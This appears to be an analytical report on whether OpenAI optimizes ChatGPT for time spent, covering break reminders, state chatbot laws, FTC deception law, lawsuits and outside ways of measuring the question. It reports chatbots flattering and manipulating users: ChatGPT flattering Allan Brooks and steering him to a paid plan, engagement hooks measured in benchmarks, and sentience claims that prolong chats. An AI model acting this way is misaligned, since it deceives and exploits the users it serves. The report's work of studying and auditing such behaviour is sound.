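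According to the paper's review of earlier work, tools built into apps and tools on the device have both reduced social media use, and the in-app tools worked better against passive features such as infinite scrolling. This gives some reason to expect that ChatGPT's reminder has an effect. However, the in-app tools include much stronger measures, such as removing the newsfeed, so the finding doesn't show how much a message reduces use if people can dismiss it with one tap. Chatting is also less passive than scrolling, because a ChatGPT user has to type or speak to continue and so already has a chance to stop after every answer.

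Timing seems to matter a good deal. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet, displayed on a water bottle, that prompted 20 desk workers to drink and move. Eight complained about prompts that arrived while they were concentrating, for example during a presentation. One participant ignored two prompts while working on a hard problem, then got up at the third, which came just after they solved it. Participants also disliked that the pet looked sad when they skipped a prompt, which made a short delay feel penalized. They wanted to keep the prompts but have a snooze button or a quiet mode.

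The study was small, looked at desk work, and relied heavily on what people said about the device, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's reminder shortens anyone's use. It does suggest that OpenAI has an honest reason to adjust the reminder's timing, because the best moment is probably just after someone finishes a task. OpenAI may be able to recognize that moment from the conversation.

The effect of tuning the reminders depends on what OpenAI measures. If it counts complaints or dismissals, the easiest improvement is to show the reminder less often, and after enough rounds of tuning hardly anyone would see it. If it instead asks people a week later whether they were glad of the interruption, it might show the reminder more often to the people who need it. OpenAI's phrase "natural and helpful" is consistent with either measure.

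### Laws that require notices

OpenAI introduced its reminder before any of the American laws below took effect, although New York had already passed its law. Most of these laws mainly aim to ensure people know they are talking to software, and only some also require suggesting a break.

| Law | In force from | Who must get recurring notices | Interval | Must suggest a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
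| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users | Every three hours | No |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | Every three hours | Yes |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | Every three hours | Yes |
| Washington's HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | All users | Every three hours, or every hour for minors | No |

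New York also requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The Governor of California (2025) announced the signing of SB 243 on 13 October. That law requires the notice to minors to suggest a break and state that the chatbot is artificial, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). OpenAI's original pop-up would not satisfy either state's law by itself, because it doesn't mention that ChatGPT is an AI.

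*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that all of them require a reminder every one or three hours that the user is talking to an AI. Xinhua (2026) reported that China's rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use and prohibit AI systems from encouraging addictive use.

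#### Whether ChatGPT is covered

ChatGPT probably falls under California's SB 243, which defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. General-purpose chatbots could therefore qualify even if companionship is not their main function, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot the law would cover. The law exempts customer service bots, internal productivity tools and a few other categories, none of which describes ChatGPT well.

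It is less certain whether New York's law applies to ChatGPT. The law depends more on how a system behaves, and it excludes systems used primarily for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. OpenAI could argue that most people use ChatGPT for those purposes. The state could answer that ChatGPT remembers its users and talks with many of them about their feelings. If the law does apply, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violations, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

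#### How much the three-hour notices can do

A notice every three hours of conversation would have reached almost no one in the 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, even among the heavier users who ended the month lonelier. SB 243 also applies to "continuing" interactions without defining the word, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that stepping away for several minutes might restart the three-hour count.

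An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. It would also have required a notice every three hours for all users. The final law requires that notice only for known minors and doesn't regulate how companies optimize for engagement. A company can add a notice without changing anything else about its chatbot, but a ban on encouraging engagement could affect how it trains the model and which version it releases.

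#### California's new time limits

California has since moved from reminders to time limits. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. From 1 July 2027, companies must by default limit users under 18 to one hour per session and two hours per day, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Only a parent can change these limits, which stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

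SB 1119 also deletes the three-hour notice for minors. The notice would have little use once the new limits apply, because a child with the default settings could never reach three hours. The new law still requires "usage reminders" but sets no interval for them. It sets no delayed date for the deletion, which would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. That appears to leave six months in which California requires neither the old break notice nor the new limits.

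Unlike the pop-up, the new law also covers return visits. Companies must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from discouraging a child's breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently. The default settings turn off push notifications. Washington's law contains similar restrictions for minors.

OpenAI supported SB 1119. Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, wrote to Newsom that the bill "establishes a strong framework" and preserves access to tools like ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI had launched that version on 18 August, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had worked with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, on a ballot measure. The two organizations halted it, but SB 1119 built on its framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*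 (2026).

OpenAI's support for the two-hour limit is better evidence than the pop-up that it will accept less time spent in ChatGPT, because the limit can stop a teenager who wants to continue. But the limit applies only to minors and also binds OpenAI's competitors, so the company wouldn't lose teenagers to a rival that lets them stay longer. OpenAI also had a lawsuit and a damaged reputation to consider. It has not announced a comparable default limit for adults.

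### What the reminder costs OpenAI

The pop-up probably costs OpenAI very little use. The loss in a given period is roughly

minutes lost = sessions that reach the threshold × share of people who stop because of the message × minutes they would have stayed

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 sessions average 10 minutes each, for a total of 10,000 minutes. If 20 of them last long enough to trigger the message and one person in ten stops because of it, two people leave. If each would otherwise have stayed another half hour, OpenAI loses 60 minutes of use, or 0.6% of the total, and saves the computing power those minutes would have used. The real numbers could be quite different, but the loss is bound to be small if long sessions are rare and most people tap "Keep chatting".

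The break reminder is consistent with OpenAI's August claim but is only weak evidence for it. A company that cared little about how much time people spent on its product would have good reason to add such a reminder, but so would a company that wanted to maximize that time and was worried about bad publicity.

Measuring the break reminder's effect on use would be more informative. OpenAI could withhold the reminder from a random group of users and compare their time on ChatGPT over several weeks with that of users who see it. Counting how many people stop when they see the reminder would not be enough, since someone who closes ChatGPT may open it again ten minutes later. If the reminder substantially reduced total use and OpenAI kept it anyway, that would be evidence that the company puts something else ahead of time spent.

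Even that result would need careful interpretation, since a company might keep an effective reminder because rested users come back more often, as in the model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*. A reminder that reduced both minutes of use and daily users would be harder for OpenAI to keep, because it would work against the goal in Turley's October 2025 memo.

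## What the statements commit OpenAI to

OpenAI said it would add break reminders to ChatGPT, and anyone could check whether it did. Few of its other statements about ChatGPT are promises that can be checked this way. Some describe how the company works now, and others describe what it hopes to achieve. This difference matters in law because a company is much easier to sue over a claim of fact than over a hope.

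### What would contradict each sentence

| What OpenAI said | Kind of statement | What would contradict it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not optimize for time spent (January 2026) | Present practice | Rewarding long chats in training, releasing a version because people use it longer, or giving a team a target for minutes | Recording minutes, or setting a target for daily users |
| It cares more about task success than about time or clicks (August 2025) | Present practice | Regularly choosing longer use over finished tasks when the two conflict | Giving time some weight |
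| It puts user trust and experience before revenue (January 2026) | Present practice | Keeping an ad format that its own data show to be damaging trust, because the format pays well | Earning more from ads while trust holds steady |
| It wants to help people thrive (August 2025) | Aim | Internal plans that show it was pursuing something else | Users who do not thrive |
| It will show reminders in long sessions (August 2025) | Specific act | Not showing them | Showing them rarely, or to little effect |
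| It is convening an expert advisory group (August 2025) | Specific act | Never forming the group | Rejecting the group's advice |
| It will always offer a way to avoid ads (January 2026) | Specific act | Withdrawing the last ad-free option | Raising the price of that option |

In the August post, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention". This is a factual claim about the company's goals, though it sounds like an aspiration. A planning document that listed holding people's attention as a goal would contradict it. That makes it easier to disprove than OpenAI's statement that it wants people to thrive, which no single document could show to be false.

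OpenAI has mostly done the specific things it promised. The reminders began on the day of the post, and in October 2026 the company still listed them among protections that "exist today", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI announced the advisory group, an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, on 14 October 2025 and kept responsibility for decisions. ChatGPT still has plans without ads.

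In August, OpenAI said "new behavior for high-stakes personal decisions" was coming soon, so that ChatGPT would help someone think through a breakup instead of telling them what to do. This promise is harder to check because OpenAI gave no date or test for it. Anyone can ask ChatGPT about a breakup, but one good answer doesn't show how it usually responds.

These acts were also the easiest parts of the two posts to carry out. The sentences about present practice would constrain OpenAI far more, but outsiders can't see whether it keeps to them.

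### How US law defines deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives consumers if:

1. it makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead;
2. the consumer it is likely to mislead is acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about the product.

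The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled. It presumes that an express claim is material, on the view that companies don't usually make claims that customers ignore. If reasonable people could read a sentence in two ways, and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one.

The same statement allows puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary people don't take it as fact. In a private suit between Pizza Hut and Papa John's, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a misleading claim of fact once the company ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut had not proved that the claim affected what people bought.

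A company's statement about its internal practices is not puffery merely because customers can't check it. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised to keep health information private and then shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. BetterHelp's users couldn't see this sharing, just as ChatGPT's users can't see how OpenAI picks a model.

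Only the FTC can enforce this federal rule. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it typically seeks an order. It can then ask for more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

### The January and August sentences under that test

The test applies most easily to OpenAI's January sentence about time spent. The sentence is an express, unqualified claim about present conduct, and OpenAI made it while announcing ads, when users had an obvious reason to wonder whether the company would now try to keep them talking. It also has more than one reasonable meaning, because OpenAI didn't specify which parts of the company it covers. If OpenAI based a release decision on time spent, it couldn't defend the sentence by saying that it had meant only the model's training.

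The obvious defense is that the sentence is true, since no target for minutes of use has become public. OpenAI could also try to rebut the presumption of materiality by showing that people choose a chatbot for its answers and its price. That argument would be awkward because OpenAI published the sentence as one of its principles.

A bolder case would be based on what the sentence implies. Someone who reads that OpenAI does not optimize for time spent may conclude that the company isn't trying to get them to use ChatGPT more. In that case, Turley's goal of raising daily active users by 5%, set three months earlier, would be relevant even though it isn't a target for time spent. OpenAI would answer that it had publicly said in August that it tracks return visits. But the January post doesn't mention them, and the FTC generally doesn't let a company correct a misleading impression in one place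 with a disclosure somewhere else. This argument is plausible but much weaker than one based on an actual target for minutes. A court would want evidence, such as a survey, that people read the sentence that way.

The August sentence is harder to challenge, since a single decision that favored longer use would hardly disprove a ranking of priorities. Its opening words are more open to dispute, because they say OpenAI cares about task success "instead of measuring success by time spent", yet its March 2026 funding announcement cited total time spent in ChatGPT as a sign of momentum. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI was publicly measuring success by time spent. OpenAI could reply that the August post was about how it judges its product, while the funding announcement compared its size with competitors'. That reply is reasonable, but the August post is still online without that qualification.

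Turley's podcast remark that OpenAI doesn't care "at all" how long people spend in ChatGPT is more absolute than either post. In a 2002 case about Nike, California's Supreme Court held that a company's public statements defending its labor practices could count as commercial speech under the state's false advertising laws. Lawyers might still argue that a podcast interview isn't advertising, and a court would probably give more weight to a published principle because listeners expect some looseness in conversation.

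State laws resemble the federal rule and often allow larger penalties. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the state's courts define a deceptive act as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment". The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. If a court counted each of a million users as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, though the court could count far fewer violations.

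Private plaintiffs face more obstacles. Under California's main consumer protection statute, for example, they must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult for someone who uses ChatGPT for free. A subscriber would have a better claim if they could show that the promise about time influenced their purchase.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's design

In the best-documented lawsuits, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking and told the public it was safe. None of these suits depends on the company's statements about time spent.

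Matthew and Maria Raine brought the best-known private case in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death over months of conversation. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death, attributed any harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This defense addresses causation and responsibility but doesn't settle whether OpenAI wanted long conversations, although Adam had evidently used ChatGPT a great deal if it directed him to help that often.

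Many similar suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, had helped file a dozen complaints in California before it brought four more on 14 October 2026. One of the October suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). California's courts are handling many of the suits together as Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which lets one judge decide questions common to the cases, such as which internal records OpenAI must hand over.

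#### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Altman personally as a defendant. Its complaint lists five kinds of deceptive statement or omission, which concern ChatGPT's safety, its abilities, its humanlike manner, how thoroughly OpenAI tests it, and the company's failure to warn of dangers. The list does not mention time spent using ChatGPT.

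Florida instead addresses prolonged use under unfair practices, accusing OpenAI of including features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". An unfairness claim doesn't require a false statement. The state must show that a practice causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. OpenAI could therefore lose even if its statements about time spent were true. It could also use its promise in its defense, but only if its records show that it kept the promise.

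Turley had argued that extra use by a subscriber brings in no extra money. Florida replies that OpenAI still has reason to want long conversations, because they provide training data and draw people into more expensive plans. OpenAI does train on users' conversations by default. But Florida doesn't estimate what the data are worth, and one more evening of small talk is probably worth little to a company with a billion users.

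Florida relies on the story of Allan Brooks to show the effect on subscriptions. ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery and told him that he would need a paid plan to develop it. He upgraded immediately. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined Brooks's logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. This disturbing record shows that flattery can lead a user to subscribe, but it covers only one man and can't show that OpenAI intended the result.

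The complaint is weakest on intent. It calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to draw users into "deeper and deeper conversations", and cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But "yes" is the right answer to many questions, and the ratio doesn't measure how long users kept talking. OpenAI blames thumbs-up ratings for the same behavior, an explanation that doesn't require any plan to prolong conversations. Florida would need internal documents to show that its own explanation is better.

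On 28 September Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the case as still under deliberation. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants the court, among other things, to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

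#### Eight more states and a wider investigation

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October 2026. Their complaints share long passages, and their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. The states say this agreeable design encouraged people to trust ChatGPT and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT operates.

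OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It cited parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Because OpenAI uses the reminders in its public defense, the missing data on whether they work matters more.

Nine state courts, now including Florida's, will consider similar claims in parallel and may well reach different conclusions. The suits are at an early stage, and the complaints contain only one side's allegations.

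A larger group of states is still investigating. In June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that the coalition has 42 members and that OpenAI says it is cooperating. California helps lead the investigation, but its November suit concerns how OpenAI tests its models and guards against cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

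OpenAI's interest in retention could cause it more trouble than any question about how much time people spend in ChatGPT. In a letter about generative AI products, which the Iowa Attorney General has published, attorneys general listed "manipulating users to increase retention" as a dark pattern, meaning a design that undermines people's ability to choose for themselves. OpenAI has never denied wanting high retention, and Turley has called it the number he would put first, so the dispute would be over which ways of raising it count as manipulation.

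#### The FTC's information orders

The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how chatbots affect children, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* noted. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement and how they measure and monitor harm. The FTC can study an industry this way without accusing anyone of breaking the law, though it can act later on what it learns.

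Studies of this kind are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in 2029.

### What the Meta litigation suggests

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has already faced the kind of case that OpenAI's critics would like to bring. In October 2023, a coalition of states accused it of designing its apps to maximize the time young people spend on them while misleading the public about the dangers, according to the Idaho Attorney General's *Meta Faces Trial as AG Labrador Fights for Idaho Kids*. A year later, a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including claims about misleading statements.

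The conflict between internal goals and public denials was clearest in a related private trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out aims to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. The lawyer compared these with Zuckerberg's 2024 testimony to Congress that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximizing time. Zuckerberg answered that Meta used to have goals for time and had since changed its approach, and he denied testifying inaccurately.

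His answer shows how much the dates matter. A goal from 2015 doesn't disprove a present-tense denial made nine years later, though it makes people less inclined to believe it. Likewise, OpenAI's HH update doesn't disprove its January 2026 sentence, but it makes people less inclined to believe that sentence. A document from after 16 January 2026 that set a target for minutes of use could disprove it, and discovery in the current suits might produce such a document if one exists.

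Zuckerberg's denial and his earlier targets were also both about time spent. OpenAI's known targets are for the number of users, so a plaintiff would first have to persuade a court that ordinary people don't distinguish between that and time spent.

Meta settled with the states in August 2026. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts the settlement at $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* says the states' consumer protection approach won $942 million, so the two figures may cover different things. The settlement shows OpenAI how much such claims can cost, but it doesn't decide whether Meta's statements about time were deceptive, and it gives other courts no ruling to follow.

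### What a stock listing would add

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It had not decided when to list and said it "may be a while", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*. By August it was reportedly considering delaying the listing until 2027 because of forecasts that the market would value it at less than $1 trillion, according to 문 (2026) in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, a Korean news report.

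Companies can discuss a confidential draft with the SEC, but they must publish the filing at least 15 days before they begin presenting the offering to investors. No public version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot know which usage measures it contains.

The eventual filing could be more informative than anything OpenAI has published about ChatGPT. Under SEC guidance from 2020, a company that reports a measure such as daily users should define it, explain how it is calculated, and say how managers use it to run the business. If OpenAI reports time spent and says that managers use it to judge ChatGPT's performance, its January statement will be hard to defend. Reporting time spent only to show the size of the business would be consistent with that statement.

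The section on risks may be just as revealing. Now that OpenAI sells ads, it might have to warn investors there, as Meta long has, that its revenue could suffer if people use its products less. Such a warning would undercut the argument that OpenAI has no financial interest in how long people stay, though it wouldn't show that the company optimizes for time spent.

#### Liability to investors

Investors could sue under two main rules. One is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets people who buy shares issued through a registration statement sue if it misstates a material fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them or that they relied on the statement. A company normally has some protection for forecasts that it labels as forecasts and accompanies with proper warnings, but that protection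 doesn't cover an initial public offering.

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 is broader, because it covers misleading statements made in connection with buying or selling any security. These can include blog posts, interviews, and statements to OpenAI's existing private investors. But investors who sue under this rule must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss.

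A fact is material here if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Vague optimism doesn't meet that standard, so "help you thrive" would almost certainly fail. A statement of belief such as "we care more" can still create liability if the company didn't sincerely hold the belief, or if it made the statement misleading by leaving out facts about the belief's basis. The January sentence is specific enough to be material, but an investor would need to explain why it affected the value of the shares.

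Shareholders might be pleased to learn that OpenAI was quietly making visits longer, since longer visits can bring in more ad revenue. They would have grounds to complain if the discovery led to lawsuits or drove users away, and the share price fell as a result. They could also complain if OpenAI had let them expect growing use while it was keeping visits short.

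## How people outside OpenAI could check

People use ChatGPT far more than they did a year ago, but this growth doesn't show whether OpenAI has made it more helpful or tuned it to hold people's attention, since either could explain the increase. Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. The figure covers all such apps, but a total for ChatGPT alone wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

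Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that total use of ChatGPT has a 95% chance of rising if OpenAI ignores time spent and a 98% chance if it optimizes for time spent. A rise then multiplies the odds that OpenAI optimizes for time spent by 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, which barely changes them. Now suppose OpenAI has to choose between a version that finishes more tasks and one that keeps people longer. If it would release the second in 5% of such cases when ignoring time spent, and in 60% when optimizing for it, then releasing it once multiplies the odds by 12.

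The cases worth looking for are decisions in which OpenAI had to choose between increasing usage and benefiting users. The HH release of April 2025 is the best-known candidate. Most methods available to outsiders don't measure this conflict directly and help mainly by showing where such a decision may have occurred.

Usage also changes for reasons unrelated to anyone's motives. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined about 324,000 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots. When the first answers took about 2.7 times as long, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about two percentage points, while the share who returned within a week hardly changed. If ChatGPT's users behave the same way, OpenAI could lengthen conversations just by installing faster chips.

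### Outside estimates of time

Market research firms don't need an app maker's help to estimate how long people use its app. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's figures of about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT (about seven minutes a day), 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini.

According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion App Users* (2026), Sensor Tower's figures are estimates based on a panel of users, app store data and statistical modeling. The count of a billion monthly users covers only the mobile app, not the website or desktop program, where people probably do much of their longer work.

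Apptopia, a rival firm, found that ChatGPT's users spent 6.4% less time in the app in December 2025 than in June (Blacker 2026, *Gen AI Chatbots*). Among the heaviest tenth of users, the average fell from 148 minutes a day to 139. OpenAI published its August statement during that period, so the decline looks like good news for the company.

The decline has several other possible causes. The content restrictions that Friar mentioned to investors took effect in the same months. New users may also have pulled the average down. If 100 people use an app for 20 minutes a day and 50 newcomers use it for 10, the average drops from 20 minutes to under 17 although nobody has cut back. The average for the heaviest tenth of users can fall in a similar way, because the top tenth of a larger group includes people who would not have ranked high enough before. Competition probably played a part too. Tech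 Times reported that Sensor Tower found Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 were spending about 5% less time in ChatGPT a month later.

Even the ranking of the apps depends on the measure. Apptopia's data for January 2026 put Claude first, at 34.7 minutes per daily user, according to Fortune (2026), whereas Sensor Tower's monthly figures put ChatGPT far ahead. Both can be right, because

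minutes per month = minutes on a day of use × days of use per month

If the average Claude user spends 34.7 minutes on it each day they use it, 120 minutes a month would mean they open it on only three or four days. This estimate is rough because it combines two firms' panels and different months. Still, a journalist could find a credible figure to support either the claim that ChatGPT holds people longest or the claim that it doesn't.

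None of these figures gives the length of a visit, which is the most natural reading of OpenAI's phrase "less time in the product". A panel firm could publish it weekly. If visits to ChatGPT grew longer in the week of a model update, and visits to rival apps did not, the likely cause would be the update, not the season or an influx of new users. The panel data would still not show whether OpenAI wanted longer visits, or whether people got more done in them.

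### What OpenAI's own data leave out

OpenAI publishes usage statistics under the name Signals. In June 2026 it reported that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

The first number has the same weakness as total hours. Someone who goes from 20 messages a week to 30 may be bringing ChatGPT six tasks instead of four, at five messages each. Or she may still have four tasks, each of which now takes seven or eight messages because the answers are worse or because ChatGPT keeps suggesting a next step.

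The doubling of tasks is weaker evidence for the more favorable reading than it seems, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had *ever* tried, using a classifier with 53 categories. That count can't go down, since a picture that a user made in November still counts in May even if she never made another.

The headline figures also come from only about six weeks of sign-ups. OpenAI sampled accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed them until 31 May, so only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months. OpenAI's description is also unclear about whether people who stopped using ChatGPT count as sending zero messages or are excluded from the average. If they are excluded, the average could rise just because the least interested users left.

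A larger release followed on 26 October, with 24 files that classify a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026) went through all of them in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and found that work-related requests fell from 51.6% of the total to 32.2%. This bears on OpenAI's claim because many personal conversations lack the clear endpoint of a work task such as getting a spreadsheet formula to work.

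OpenAI printed the full instructions it gave its classifier, so others can try them on their own data. Its data leave out business accounts, its coding agent Codex, deleted accounts, and people who don't let OpenAI train on their chats. The files also can't be used to test the August statement, because they classify single messages and don't show how long a visit lasted, how soon a person came back or whether the task got done. With one more set of instructions for the classifier, OpenAI could publish the monthly share of replies that end with an offer nobody asked for.

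### Chat logs with a survey attached

Researchers can study ChatGPT without OpenAI's help by asking users to share their conversations. Unlike panels, these logs contain the request, the answer, and any follow-up from the user. But often there is no follow-up. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations in which someone wanted help buying something. In 49 of them, the user never wrote another message about the purchase, so the logs don't show whether they bought the item, gave up, or went to a shop to look at it.

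Treating every conversation with at least two user messages as a sign of interest in the purchase would have overstated that interest by 28%. Of the 67 conversations, 23 had at least two messages from the user, but in five of those the later messages were about something else.

Researchers therefore need to ask people, preferably some days later, whether the task got done and whether the time was well spent. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of finished tasks from 70% to 66% after an update, they would need answers on about 2,100 tasks from before the update and 2,100 from after it. A university could manage this, though not every time OpenAI changes a model.

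Donated logs can also show which replies precede long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed the chat histories of people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

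This is a correlation, and romance may be a sign of a long attachment instead of its cause. The participants had also got into serious trouble with chatbots, so researchers can learn little from them about typical users. Relying on volunteers is a general problem with this method, because people who share their chats are likely to be unusual in some way. But outsiders could still watch for whether such messages become more common after an update. If they did, conversations would probably get longer, even if no one at OpenAI had considered how long they lasted.

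### Tests of the model's behavior

A researcher can test a model's behavior without any users by sending it a fixed set of messages and grading the replies. The researcher can repeat the test for every new version.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts meant to draw out six kinds of manipulative behavior. They sent each prompt once to each of 14 models and had three of those models grade all the answers, including their own. In the "user retention" category, GPT-4o showed the behavior in 84% of cases. The average was 77%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest, at 41%.

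The category's name is misleading here. Kran and colleagues tested whether the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship with the user, and did not measure session length or return visits. They also designed the prompts to provoke the behavior, so the 84% figure doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The models they tested are also now old.

HumaneBench, a newer test from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, comes about as close to checking the August statement as any behavior test has. It measures whether a model respects and protects human well-being, according to Built In. ForkLog reported that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were among the few of the 15 models tested that kept to humane principles when told to ignore them. But even without that instruction, models nudged people to keep chatting after exchanges that had already lasted hours.

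The most recent scores are in *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote a design code with help from psychologists and from safety staff at AI companies. One of its rules forbids "engagement hooks", which are tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for.

They then searched a public collection of 3.2 million messages to ChatGPT for ones that had led it to break a rule. They kept 322 and added 647 rewritten variants. They checked the replies of 26 models against the rules each message might lead a model to break. Claude Opus 4.6 graded all 3,147 checks for each model.

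| Model | Release | Share of checks failed, all nine rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |

OpenAI's models have clearly improved on this test. GPT-6 Astra also came second on 229 longer conversations that Huang and colleagues keep private so that companies can't train on them, failing 24.0% of checks. But the scores combine nine rules, most of which concern flattery, invented feelings and passing for human. An overall score can improve while the model gets worse on one rule, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on disclosing that it is an AI. The drop from 27.2% to 19.2% therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's models now use fewer hooks.

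Hooks were also hard to measure. When the researchers reworded a few prompts without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more than for any other rule. Two people who graded the same reply for hooks agreed 95% of the time. Claude's grades matched theirs 82.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4's only 57.5%. Each percentage comes from only a few dozen comparisons, but together they suggest that people can recognize hooks reliably and that an auditor should have people check at least some of the grades.

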